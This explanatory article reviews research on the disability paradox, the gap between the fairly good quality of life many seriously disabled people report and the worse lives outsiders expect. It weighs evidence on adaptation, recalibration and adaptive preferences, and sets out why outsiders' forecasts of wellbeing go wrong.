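# The disability paradox and outsiders' misjudgment of others' wellbeing

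## What the disability paradox is

The disability paradox is the gap between the good quality of life that many people with serious disabilities report and the poor one that outsiders expect. An outsider here is anyone who judges life with a condition they don't have, such as a member of the public, a doctor or nurse, or even a close relative. Albrecht and Devlieger named the gap in *The disability paradox* (1999), but researchers had measured it long before. In *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* (1978), David Sackett and George Torrance reported that kidney dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people asked to imagine the treatment guessed 0.39.

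These ratings are health-state utilities, numbers that value life in a given state of health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Sackett and Torrance used the time trade-off, a question about how much remaining life a person would give up to be rid of a condition. If a woman finds ten years on dialysis and 5.6 years in full health equally good, her utility for dialysis is 5.6 divided by 10, or 0.56. The patients' figure therefore amounts to giving up 4.4 years in every ten, and the healthy respondents' figure to giving up 6.1. The patients thought dialysis was bad, but a good deal less bad than healthy people did.

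Most research on the paradox asks people to rate their own quality of life, often by picking from a short list of words running from poor to excellent, which is more direct than asking what they would trade. Pols and Limburg (2015), in *A Matter of Taste?*, quote the World Health Organization's definition of quality of life, which is roughly how people see their position in life, given their culture and their own goals, expectations, standards and concerns. Subjective wellbeing is narrower. It is how good a life feels or seems to the person living it, and psychologists measure it as mood or life satisfaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, philosophers typically use "wellbeing" to mean how well a life is in fact going for the person who has it. Health is separate from all of these. A person who loses the use of her legs is less healthy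 than she would otherwise have been, but not necessarily worse off overall. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* draws this distinction.

### The 1999 interviews

Albrecht and Devlieger held semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities, working from a list of topics but letting the conversation follow the answers. Of the respondents with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger took this as confirming that the paradox exists.

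Albrecht and Devlieger mainly wanted to explain why some people with serious disabilities think their lives are good and others do not. They argued that, for both groups, quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on keeping up harmonious relationships with other people and with one's surroundings. In *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) define the body as physical function, the mind as rational and intellectual capacities, and spirit as a sense of belonging to some higher order or of having a purpose beyond oneself. On this view, a person can lose a great deal of physical function and still restore the balance.

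Those who reported a poor quality of life had not managed this. Hoppe (2013), in *Chronic Illness as a Source of Happiness*, summarises the difference as pain, fatigue and loss of control. Pols and Limburg note that the complaints Albrecht and Devlieger quote include constant pain, fatigue and the inability to communicate. Most of these complaints are not about missing functions such as walking or seeing, which are what outsiders tend to picture when they think of a disability.

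All 153 interviewees had disabilities, so the interviews measure only one side of the gap. For the other side, Albrecht and Devlieger relied on earlier work. In a passage that Hoppe reproduces, they cite publications from 1988 and 1990 for the claim that the general population has consistently held negative attitudes towards people with disabilities. Because they interviewed nobody without a disability, we also can't compare the 54.3% with the share of the respondents' neighbours who would have called their own lives good. Interviews at a single point in time also can't establish what causes what. Harmonious relationships may make a life good, but a person who is content for other reasons may also describe her relationships as harmonious.

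Other studies compare people with and without disabilities, and their results conflict. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, a list of findings that the campaign group Not Dead Yet compiled in consultation with her, cites a 1973 comparison of 190 physically disabled people with 195 people without disabilities. The two groups did not differ in life satisfaction, frustration or mood. All the findings on the list support the same conclusion, as one might expect from a campaign document. Hoppe cites conflicting research, including a 1990 study that found lower life satisfaction among people with disabilities, especially those with several, and a 2002 study that found a lower quality of life among people with multiple sclerosis than in the general population. Either result is consistent with the paradox, which requires only that people with disabilities rate their lives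 well above what outsiders expect. They can do that while still rating their lives somewhat below average.

Mavaddat and colleagues came closest to testing the balance account on new people. They interviewed 28 stroke survivors in the UK four to six months after the stroke and identified those whose self-rated health did not match their disability. Eight rated their health good or excellent despite significant physical disability, and seven rated it fair or poor although they had hardly any. The eight talked about small daily goals, control over their bodies, gratitude, and encouragement from family and therapists. The seven talked about pain, tiredness and worry over whether they would recover. These answers fit the 1999 account well, but partly because the researchers sorted them under Albrecht and Devlieger's own headings of body, mind, spirit and environment. The sample also included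 nobody with both significant disability and poor self-rated health, the group that would show what happens when the balance fails. The researchers also asked about health, whereas Albrecht and Devlieger had asked about quality of life. The literature often treats the two as interchangeable. *Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012), for example, studied the paradox through the perceived health of 18,760 people in a Swiss national survey.

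### Whether it is a paradox at all

The geographer and ethicist Tom Koch quickly replied, in *The illusion of paradox* (2000), that there was no paradox to explain. According to the summary of his reply in *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, social support, money, a person's outlook or ways of coping could account for the good reports.

Koch set out the reasoning at more length five years later, when he attacked two teams of researchers who worked with QALYs. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life multiplied by its health-state utility. Koch (2005), in *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers*, argues that the good reports look strange only to someone who already believes that a physical condition determines how good a life is. He rejects that belief. How well a life goes depends also on age, education,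 work, income, family and support, and for a person with a disability it depends on such things as curb cuts and transport. A description of the condition leaves all of this out. Healthy people who answer questions about blindness or paraplegia therefore fall back on the only perspective they have, that of someone who sees or walks, and in Koch's words "they judge out of ignorance". He compares them to a teenager on a date trying to grasp a successful marriage of twenty years. (Psychologists have a related idea, the focusing illusion, in which people overrate one feature of life because their attention is on it.)

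Koch is right that disabled people's reports of a good life do not contradict outsiders' mistaken expectations, and that the reports are not puzzling once those expectations are given up. This removes the need for the word "paradox", but the gap between the reports and the expectations remains. Koch's own complaint that outsiders judge out of ignorance depends on that gap, because it assumes they get the answer wrong. His view is also closer to Albrecht and Devlieger's than the title of his reply suggests. They too held that relationships and surroundings decide much of how a life goes, but they used this to explain the paradox, while Koch uses it to argue for dropping the term.

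Hoppe also worries that calling happiness with a disability paradoxical perpetuates the idea that the two are incompatible. Philosophers have had similar doubts. The essay *Disability and the Goods of Life* treats the paradox as only an alleged one and tries to dissolve it by examining how far sensory, mobility, intellectual and social disabilities affect four goods: happiness, rewarding relationships, knowledge and achievement.

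Pols and Limburg agree that there is something to explain but think Albrecht and Devlieger explained it wrongly. They studied people in the Netherlands with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the voluntary muscles and kills half of patients within three years of diagnosis. They interviewed 11 patients who were using or expecting a feeding tube through the stomach wall, and drew on a colleague's material about 28 more.

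One of these patients, Piet, had said at the start of his illness that he would not want to go on once he needed a tube. But he had never wanted a wheelchair either, and now he was asking his wife to push him so they could go out together. Another, Mr Jansen, refused the tube until he had a choking fit and his family thought he was dying. He then agreed to it and, according to his wife, even looked forward to it. Some of this may be hedonic adaptation, the fading of an event's effect on mood over time, or scale recalibration, a change in what a person means by a given answer. Pols and Limburg add a plainer reason, that the tube had become a different thing for Mr Jansen because it now solved a problem he actually had.

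Pols and Limburg object to the balance account because of how such people talked about their lives. When Mrs Ralphs, who could no longer get out of bed, talked about her quality of life, she mentioned the birthday party her three children had just given her and the fact that her mind was clear. She did not weigh these against her loss of movement. They conclude that people take a question about quality of life to be about what is good in their lives, and answer by naming the good things left to them. People stop counting the disability and treat it as a fact of life, like the local climate. Nausea, constant pain and exhaustion are different, because they get in the way of enjoying anything.

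On Pols and Limburg's view, a happy marriage mostly cannot make up for constant pain, because the pain spoils the marriage too. It could if people weighed the good in their lives against the bad. Pols and Limburg's evidence is thin, though. The few dozen people they cite all had the same fast-progressing disease and spoke largely about a feeding tube, and nobody asked them to rate their lives and then explain the rating. Their comments do not show that Albrecht and Devlieger misread their own interviewees, most of whom presumably had more time to reflect on their lives. Both accounts agree that pain and fatigue matter more than lost function, and Pols and Limburg conclude that researchers should not use a patient's level of functioning as a stand-in for quality of life.

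Not all of these patients report that things are fine. James no longer spent hours trying to eat, but he was now stuck at home waiting for nurses to change his feeding bags, and he said his daily life had become worse.

### Who the outsiders are

Outsiders might misjudge the wellbeing of people with a condition because they have never met anyone who has it. Clinicians are a good test of this explanation, since they meet such people every day.

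The best-known figures concern spinal cord injury. Among people with high-level quadriplegia, paralysis of all four limbs from an injury high in the spine, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought their own would be average or better if they acquired quadriplegia. The figures are widely cited from Gill, whose list credits them to a 1994 study by K. A. Gerhart and colleagues in *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Loose wording can't explain a gap of 69 percentage points. However, "average or better" is a lower bar than the "good or excellent" of the 1999 interviews, so the 86% and the 54.3% are not directly comparable. Emergency staff also see these patients in the first hours after the injury, which are not representative of their later lives, and seldom meet them again years later.

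Rehabilitation staff don't have that excuse, because they work with patients for weeks or months. Yet Gill also cites a 1990 study in which patients in rehabilitation after spinal cord injury reported about as much depression as the general population, while hospital staff consistently overestimated the patients' depression.

This low expectation is close to a consensus among physicians at large. In *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care*, Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 practising physicians in the United States, and 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than people without. This is weaker evidence that physicians are wrong than it looks, because "worse" covers a small shortfall as well as a large one, and some of the studies that Hoppe cites do find a shortfall.

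Researchers can also doubt disabled people's accounts of their own wellbeing. Hoppe interviewed Sarah, a former doctor with multiple sclerosis who spent most of the day in bed and depended on eight carers. Sarah said she led a good life, with visits from friends and trips out in her electric wheelchair. Hoppe left feeling sorry for her and doubting that she was as happy as she claimed.

Relatives and paid carers know the person best, and their judgments carry particular weight when she has difficulty answering for herself. Researchers then often ask one of them to answer on her behalf, as a proxy. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* (Ijezie, Healy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 studies, of which 11 relied on caregivers' reports alone and 16 combined them with self-reports. Adults with Down syndrome rated their quality of life higher than their proxies did. The review doesn't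 give the size of the gap, and a single figure would mean little because the studies used 51 different instruments between them. All the studies came from high-income countries.

Ignorance of the kind Koch describes is unlikely to explain this case by itself. A mother who has lived with her son for thirty years knows a great deal about his life. She may still judge it by what she would want for herself, or she may notice troubles that he does not mention. A gap between two ratings does not show which one is wrong, and some of the error could lie in the self-reports. Ijezie and colleagues list cognitive impairment, speech difficulties and response biases among the obstacles to getting reliable answers from people with Down syndrome.

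## Whether people with disabilities report their wellbeing accurately

A man with emphysema who rates his life at 7 out of 10 could be giving an inaccurate rating without lying. He may now use 7 to describe a lower level of wellbeing than he did before he fell ill. If a hospital sent the survey, he may answer with his illness in mind rather than his job and family. He may misremember how he has felt lately, or try to seem happier than he is for the sake of the people who look after him. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities.

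### Whether the scale has shifted

Scale recalibration does happen when people rate their health. In *What Is Perfect Health to an 85-Year-Old?*, Peter Ubel and colleagues (2005) asked people to rate their health from 0 to 100 but varied what 100 stood for. People gave about the same ratings whether 100 meant perfect health, with no age specified, or perfect health for someone their age. They gave lower ratings when 100 meant perfect health for a 20-year-old. People therefore seem to allow for their age even when they aren't asked to. Someone with a disability might similarly call her life good when she means good for someone with her disability.

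In *Are They Really That Happy?*, Heather Lacey and colleagues (2008) tested whether illness makes patients more generous with the rating scale by comparing people with and without emphysema. If it did, the patients should also have given higher ratings to conditions unrelated to emphysema. Both groups rated those conditions similarly, so a general change in what the numbers mean can't explain why they disagreed about emphysema. The test is less likely to detect an allowance that patients make only when rating their own lives, which is the kind the age experiment found.

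In *Why Are You Calling Me?* (2006), Dylan Smith, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues surveyed people with Parkinson's disease and varied whether the introduction made it plain that they were being contacted as patients. The introduction changed how satisfied they said they were with their health, but not with their lives. A survey's introduction is therefore more likely to bias studies that measure the paradox through self-rated health, such as Fellinghauer and colleagues' Swiss study, than studies of life satisfaction.

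### Mood through the day

When people rate their life as a whole, they may misremember how they felt or claim to be happier than they are. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid both problems by repeatedly asking people how they felt at that moment. They recruited 49 patients in Michigan with kidney failure who spent about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filtered their blood. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same race and sex and similar age and education.

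Patients and controls each carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped once at random in each 90-minute or two-hour stretch of the day, and the person picked one of five answers from very unpleasant (-2) to very pleasant (2). Patients answered 39 times on average and controls 43 times. Before and after the week, the researchers also asked people to estimate their usual mood, to recall the week, and to imagine being in the other group's position.

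| Average mood, from -2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy controls |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | -0.38 |
| Imagining life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The patients and the healthy people did not differ significantly in measured mood (the difference was 0.13 points), in any of nine separate emotions, or in overall life satisfaction. The patients also remembered their week accurately, while the healthy people remembered theirs as worse than it had been. The patients' accuracy is hard to reconcile with the idea that they exaggerate how well they feel.

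The healthy controls expected that they would feel bad on average on dialysis, whereas the patients felt good on average. But the patients overestimated how good they would feel without kidney disease. They predicted an average mood of 1.16, well above the 0.83 reported by people who didn't have it. Riis and colleagues conclude that patients don't realise how far they have adapted. People can apparently report their current mood accurately even if they misjudge how they would feel if they were well.

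Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and the most miserable may have declined. To check this, the researchers gave a short questionnaire to most of those who declined, and their average mood was 0.74, much like the participants'. The study was also too small to reliably detect a difference in mood below about 0.23. But a difference of that size would be less than a quarter of the drop the controls expected dialysis to cause in their own mood, from 0.67 in a typical week to -0.38.

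Riis and colleagues could not rule out recalibration, meaning that patients may call "very pleasant" what a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". They doubted it, partly because in their earlier work the gap between patients and others grew when the points on the scale were clearly defined. Clear definitions should have narrowed the gap if vague scales had caused it.

The result may not apply to conditions that cause constant pain or exhaustion. The patients reported hardly more pain than the controls and no more tiredness, while pain and fatigue were the main complaints of the people who told Albrecht and Devlieger that their lives were poor. Nobody had measured the patients' mood before they fell ill. If they had been unusually cheerful, their mood could have dropped a good deal and still matched that of the controls.

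### People followed from before onset

Panel studies can measure people's wellbeing before they become disabled, because they interview the same large sample every year or two and some respondents become disabled along the way. Until these studies appeared, the usual evidence for hedonic adaptation was a small 1978 comparison of paraplegic accident victims, lottery winners and ordinary people. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the accident victims were significantly less satisfied than the controls, though many writers cite the comparison as proof that paraplegics end up as happy as anyone else.

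In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas published the bleakest panel results. He tracked 679 Germans and 272 Britons from several years before they became disabled to several years after. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little.

Oswald and Powdthavee used the same two surveys and found that life satisfaction partly recovered after people became disabled. Their British respondents were all too disabled to work. They classed those who could still do housework, climb stairs, dress and walk for ten minutes as moderately disabled, and those who were unable to do at least one of these as severely disabled. On a scale from 1 to 7, moderate disability lowered life satisfaction by 0.41 points at first and by 0.20 after three years, a recovery of about half. Severe disability lowered it by 0.60 points at first and by about 0.4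 after three years, a recovery of about a third. This remaining loss was slightly larger than the loss associated with being widowed (0.35) in the same analysis.

These figures come from a fixed-effects model, which compares people only with themselves in other years. Oswald and Powdthavee found no recovery when they used a random-effects model, which also draws on differences between people. The fixed-effects model is better here because people who become disabled tend to be less satisfied beforehand, and comparing them with other people can make that earlier difference look like an effect of disability. Oswald and Powdthavee suspected that Lucas's methods were closer to random effects, but said they couldn't fully explain why their results differed from his.

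The raw data also include only 61 Britons who answered in the two years before onset and stayed disabled for the two years after it. Their average fell from 4.8 before onset to 3.7 in the year of onset, then rose to 4.1 two years later, but that increase is small enough to be chance.

Later studies disagree about whether life satisfaction recovers after the onset of disability. Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, found that German men of working age eventually returned to their earlier satisfaction. *Can time heal all wounds?* reports a full return among older Europeans. But Infurna and Wiest (2018), in *The Effect of Disability Onset Across the Adult Life Span*, found substantial and lasting declines among 4,372 Germans.

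Part of the disagreement may come from mixing people who recover physically with people who do not. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, separated them in a sample of more than 3,500 older Europeans who had begun to have trouble with everyday tasks such as dressing. People whose trouble was short-lived returned on average to their earlier wellbeing, while those whose trouble lasted had a larger drop in wellbeing and adapted much less. At onset, life satisfaction fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a broader measure of quality of life fell by 0.23, and symptoms of depression worsened by 0.27. A study that measures only life satisfaction could therefore understate the harm.

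Age is another complication. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) argues that many of the people Lucas followed were old and in general decline, so we can learn little about younger people from their failure to regain their earlier wellbeing. Pagán-Rodríguez's result for working-age men fits this argument, but Infurna and Wiest's fits less well, since they found the steepest declines among people who became disabled either before 40 or after 65.

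Wellbeing also varies widely among people with disabilities. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* followed 307 people who became disabled, and after four years the moderately agreeable ones were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than the moderately disagreeable ones. In Australia, *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* tracked 3,724 people who were already disabled in 2011. Over the next ten years, quality of life stayed high for about 33% and low for 36.5%, and it improved or worsened for the rest. But that study's index directly counts physical function and pain, so a low score is partly a measure of the disability itself.

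In the panel studies, reported wellbeing falls at the onset of disability, so disabled people are not simply saying that everything is fine. Oswald and Powdthavee add that a lasting drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that people rescale their answers. A lasting drop does rule out complete rescaling, but it could still occur with partial rescaling, in which case the true loss would be larger than the reported one.

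Comparing different answers from the same people gives better evidence. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (2023) followed 9,543 people in the UK through the onset of a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and their ratings of their own health both dropped sharply, but their life satisfaction recovered more, and they continued to report poor health. If they had started giving everything higher ratings, their health ratings would probably have recovered to a similar degree.

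### Permanent and reversible colostomies

If people adapted to a condition only by getting used to it, two groups with the same condition should adapt at the same speed. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, tested this on patients who had just been given an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. The operation might later be reversed for 41 of the patients and was permanent for the other 30.

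Over six months, life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 7 among the permanent patients and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those with hope of a reversal, whom one would expect to be happier. On a ladder from 0 to 10, the permanent group rose from 5.57 to 6.89 and the reversible group fell from 5.80 to 5.29. Only the permanent group's changes were statistically significant. Symptoms bothered both groups about equally. Smith and colleagues suggest that people put off adapting while they think they may not need to, or that they keep comparing their present life with the better one they expect.

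Only 33 patients in the study gave usable answers at both the start and the end. Patients were also not randomly assigned to the two groups. More patients in the permanent group had had cancer, for example, although the researchers adjusted for this.

The ladder also illustrates how hard it is to separate adaptation from recalibration. Its top rung stands for the best possible life for the person answering. A patient who expects a reversal can still count a life without the bag as possible. Someone who knows that the bag is permanent may no longer do so, and would then rate her present life a few rungs higher even if she feels no better. The rise in life satisfaction is harder to explain this way, but one of its questions is about how close life is to the person's ideal, which can also change.

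### Surroundings and support

A person's report of high wellbeing is easier to believe if something in their life explains it. In the Swiss survey, Fellinghauer and colleagues found no direct link between impairment and perceived health after taking all the other factors into account. Every path between the two ran through circumstances such as social support, marriage and paid work, and then through limits on what people could do, such as shopping or using public transport. A man who uses a wheelchair but has a supportive wife and good equipment may face few such limits, and may therefore rate his health as good.

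This fits the view that disabled people are reporting real differences in their lives. The support is modest because the survey took place at one point in time and did not ask about life satisfaction. The list of impairments also included poor sleep, tiredness and obesity, and about 70% of respondents had at least one of the listed impairments, so the result applies more to common health problems than to serious disability. Research on spinal cord injury is more relevant. According to Replication Index, people paralysed in all four limbs are about as satisfied with life as people paralysed only in the legs, and the best predictors of satisfaction are having enough money and feeling healthy.

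### Whether an accurate report can rest on lowered standards

Even if a woman with a disability reports her satisfaction accurately, without recalibrating the scale or hiding unhappiness, a critic can still object that she is satisfied only because she has learned to want less. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, a preference or standard that a person has lowered to fit limited options. The standard examples are people in severe poverty or oppression who say they are content. Most of us would not conclude from this that poverty and oppression do them no harm.

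There is evidence that disabled people's standards change. Replication Index cites a 2014 study by Bogart, who found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with life than people who acquired one later. Whether people were born disabled mattered more than how long they had been disabled, which would be surprising if adaptation depended only on time. Replication Index's explanation is that people born with a disability form their ideals around it, while people who acquire one have to revise the ideals they already had. But a revised ideal isn't necessarily a lower one. A runner who takes up wheelchair basketball has changed her goals, but that alone doesn't show that she has settled for less.

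The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016), replies that the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. We discount a contented poor person's testimony about poverty because we have other reasons to think poverty is bad for her. To discount a disabled person's testimony in the same way, we must already believe that disability is bad for her, which is the question her testimony was meant to help answer. Someone who thought it was bad to be gay could use the same reasoning to dismiss the testimony of contented gay people. Barnes thinks disability is more like being gay than like being poor. In her view, it can make life harder, especially in an unwelcoming society, but it doesn't by itself make a person worse off.

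To sustain the objection, the critic must show that a person's standards have fallen and give a reason, independent of outsiders' expectations, to prefer the old ones. Some such reasons come from disabled people themselves, including the lasting drops in the panel studies and many patients' willingness to give up years of life to be cured. Barnes can answer that a drop after onset may reflect a lost job, other people's prejudice or the difficulty of the change, rather than the disability. The critic must also deal with the mood data. Lowered standards can't easily explain why a patient feels good during an afternoon on dialysis, because a mood isn't a judgment against a standard. The critic would have to argue that a good life requires more than good moods, and that the patient lacks some of what else it requires.

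Barnes's reply only has to stop critics from dismissing disabled people's testimony. It does not show that the testimony is right, or that a disabled person would be no better off without her disability. To show that, Barnes would need to establish that no independent reason for thinking disability is bad is as good as our reasons for thinking poverty is bad. That is more plausible for deafness than for a disease that causes constant pain, which people who have it commonly say makes their lives worse.

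## Why outsiders predict worse lives than people report

A woman asked how happy she would be with paralysed legs has to make an affective forecast, a prediction of how she would feel in a future or imagined situation. She pictures the paralysis, works out what it would change, imagines how she would feel about those changes and for how long, and turns the result into a rating. According to *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors*, people are good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad, but they usually overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call this the impact bias. The healthy people who expected an average mood of -0.38 on dialysis overestimated in this way. The overestimate could come from any of the four steps.

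### Picturing the condition

A question about blindness leaves the person answering to imagine most of the details. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, point out that "going blind" could mean losing one's sight slowly from a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a burning house. People imagine one version and often forget that there are others. In *Perceptions of the impact of disability and impairment on health*, young able-bodied people judged the same impairment differently depending on whether the description included adaptations.

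People who know someone with the condition start with a more accurate picture of life with it. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated 43% bad moods and 32% good, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% bad and 53% good. The students were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Lack of contact also can't fully explain outsiders' errors, since rehabilitation staff know many such patients and still overestimate how depressed they are.

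### The focusing illusion

An outsider with an accurate picture of paraplegia can still give it too much weight when judging the wellbeing of someone who has it, an error called the focusing illusion. Schkade and Kahneman argue that once paraplegia is no longer new, a person who has it spends much of the day thinking about other things, such as food or gossip. An outsider who is asked how happy that person is thinks about paraplegia because the question brings it up.

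Their main evidence comes from a study of region and life satisfaction, not disability. They randomly assigned 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California to one of two tasks. Some rated their own satisfaction with life, from -5 to 5. Others rated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. After adjustment for differences such as ethnicity, Californians rated their own lives only 0.01 points higher than Midwesterners did. But Midwestern students predicted a Californian advantage of 0.57 points, and Californian students predicted one of 0.64.

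The Californians were much more satisfied with their climate, by 2.35 points, but this made no difference to their satisfaction with life. Students gave climate slightly more weight when they thought about a different region, rating its importance at 3.28 out of 5, compared with 3.06 for their own. But the predicted Californian advantage disappeared when Schkade and Kahneman controlled statistically for how satisfied the students expected people to be with the climate or with cultural opportunities. They acknowledge that a halo effect could explain some of this, because students who thought well of California in general may have rated everything there more highly.

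There appears to be no direct replication of the study. According to the behavioural science blog Data Colada, a 2014 analysis of about a million Americans by Lucas and Lawless found that the weather had no effect on life satisfaction. This fits the finding that climate matters little, but the analysis concerned daily weather, not regional climate, and didn't test anyone's predictions.

The study is also an imperfect model for disability. Climate did not matter to overall satisfaction, whereas the panel studies found that becoming disabled lowers it, sometimes for years. Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge in a footnote that the illusion is less severe when people focus on something that really matters.

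The California data suggest another explanation for part of the disability gap. The students rated their own lives at 2.79 on average and the lives of similar students elsewhere at 1.99. This difference of 0.80 is larger than the advantage either group predicted for California. If people generally think others are less satisfied than they are themselves, outsiders would rate disabled people's lives too low even if they understood disability perfectly. *What would it be like for me and for you?* (2009) criticises earlier research for mixing up the difference between judging oneself and judging someone else with the difference between having a condition and not having it. The tendency to rate others' lives lower can't explain the dialysis forecasts, though, because there the healthy people were imagining themselves as patients.

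### The onset and the years after it

Schkade and Kahneman note that people also tend to judge what it is like to be paraplegic by imagining what it is like to become paraplegic. The first weeks are likely to be the worst and are a poor guide to life ten years later, and people born with a disability never go through that change.

People know that time helps. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people start from their first reaction and then adjust it for the passage of time, but not by enough. When something bad happens, people also make excuses, find consolations and reinterpret the event until it hurts less. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system. People mostly don't notice themselves doing this, so they leave it out of their forecasts, an error called immune neglect.

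Gilbert and colleagues looked for this error among students at the University of Texas. The 194 students who had never been through a breakup rated their present happiness at 5.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, and predicted it would be 3.89 two months after a breakup. Students who had been through a breakup in the past two months rated their happiness at 5.42. The researchers noted that some of these students may have ended the relationship themselves, which would make the comparison unfair.

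They therefore studied academics who had been refused tenure (a permanent post), an outcome hardly anyone wants. Assistant professors predicted an average happiness of 3.42 over the five years after a refusal, while people refused tenure within the past five years reported 4.71, though there were only seven of them. Forecasts of good events were sometimes accurate. Single students predicted an average happiness of 5.79 after six months in a relationship, and students in relationships reported about that level. Immune neglect predicts this difference between good and bad events, since people have no need to talk themselves out of feeling good.

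Unlike a breakup, a disability usually continues, so we can't infer from these studies how much people adapt to disability. They show only that people tend to underestimate their own resilience. Outsiders may also miss some side effects of adapting. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of arguments about who should value health states, gives the example of a woman with multiple sclerosis who gets less upset by small daily frustrations than she used to.

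People who have just become disabled make the opposite error and expect their wellbeing to improve more than it does. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) asked people who had recently lost a limb to rate their wellbeing and predict it for three months later. The 32 patients with usable answers started at 56.2 points, expected to reach 63.4 and ended at 56.1. People with new colostomies expected to gain about ten points in a month and gained about four, though they remembered gaining nine. The amputees first answered about six weeks after surgery, so much of their adaptation may already have happened, and perhaps they expected the improvement of those weeks to continue.

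### Choosing a number

Finally, an outsider's rating depends partly on her own health and on how the question is set up. In *It must be awful for them* (2006), Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues described lung conditions of differing severity to 159 patients with lung disease and 196 people without it, recruited while waiting for jury duty. The mildest condition caused shortness of breath only after heavy exertion, such as jogging three blocks, while the most severe caused it even when sitting in a chair. Everyone rated quality of life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health).

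| Average rating when people saw only one case | Patients | People without lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest case | 70.3 | 54.9 |
| Most severe case | 41.6 | 39.1 |
| Difference | 29 | 16 |

The patients rated the mildest case about 15 points higher than the healthy people did, but the most severe case only 2.5 points higher. Lacey and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they are now, and that each further loss matters less than the one before. To a healthy person both cases are losses, and the initial decline from full health accounts for most of the drop in their ratings. Most of the patients had a condition between the two cases in severity, so they saw the mildest case as a gain and the most severe as a loss.

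How the task was set up affected the ratings more than the raters' own health did. Across the two groups, the difference between the mildest and most severe cases was 21 points when people saw one case and 54 when they saw five side by side. People who have nothing to compare a case with tend to choose a number near the middle. So the healthy raters' score of 54.9 may not mean they believed that getting out of breath while jogging takes away nearly half of a person's quality of life.

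### Testing the explanations on disability

If outsiders go wrong because they focus on the disability, getting them to think about the rest of life should improve their predictions. This approach worked with football fans. In *Focalism* (2000), Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues asked 88 student fans to predict how happy they would be after a win and after a loss against a rival university. About half first estimated how many hours they would spend on ordinary activities, such as classes and meals, on a day shortly after the game. These students expected the result to affect their happiness over the following three days less than the others did, apparently because they expected to think about it less.

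Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001) asked in *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions* whether the focusing illusion also explains why outsiders underrate life with a chronic condition. In a 2005 experiment, three of the same researchers had people imagine being disabled and think about the details of everyday life. Hikmiah and Rahajeng (2020) report in *Sawang-sinawang* that the result was not significant.

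Hikmiah and Rahajeng adapted three exercises from that experiment for 196 Indonesian students, who imagined an accident that left them permanently disabled. One group rated how the disability would affect eight ordinary experiences, such as seeing friends, paying taxes and sitting in traffic. Another group did the same for the five activities that had taken up most of their previous day. The third listed three things that would get worse, three that would stay the same and three that would get better. That group predicted the highest quality of life, 49.9 out of 100, compared with 45.0 in the group that rated ordinary experiences and 39.6 in the group that rated the previous day's activities. Hikmiah and Rahajeng conclude that the exercises reduced the focusing illusion. But every group did an exercise, so the study can't show whether any exercise raised predictions, and the one about the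 previous day may have lowered them.

The focusing explanation could be right despite these results. A football score doesn't change what a student has for lunch, but paralysis would affect travel, sport and many visits to friends. Someone who considers how a disability would affect each part of her day may find more losses than she had thought of, and she is still focusing on the disability. But the explanation implied that such exercises would help, and neither study shows that they do, so the football and California results can't be assumed to apply to disability.

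Reminding people that they can adapt was more successful. In *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2005) report that, in their earlier research, people gave paraplegia significantly higher values after an exercise that asked them to consider their own ability to adapt to difficult situations. This supports the view that outsiders neglect adaptation, but doesn't show how much of the gap this explains.

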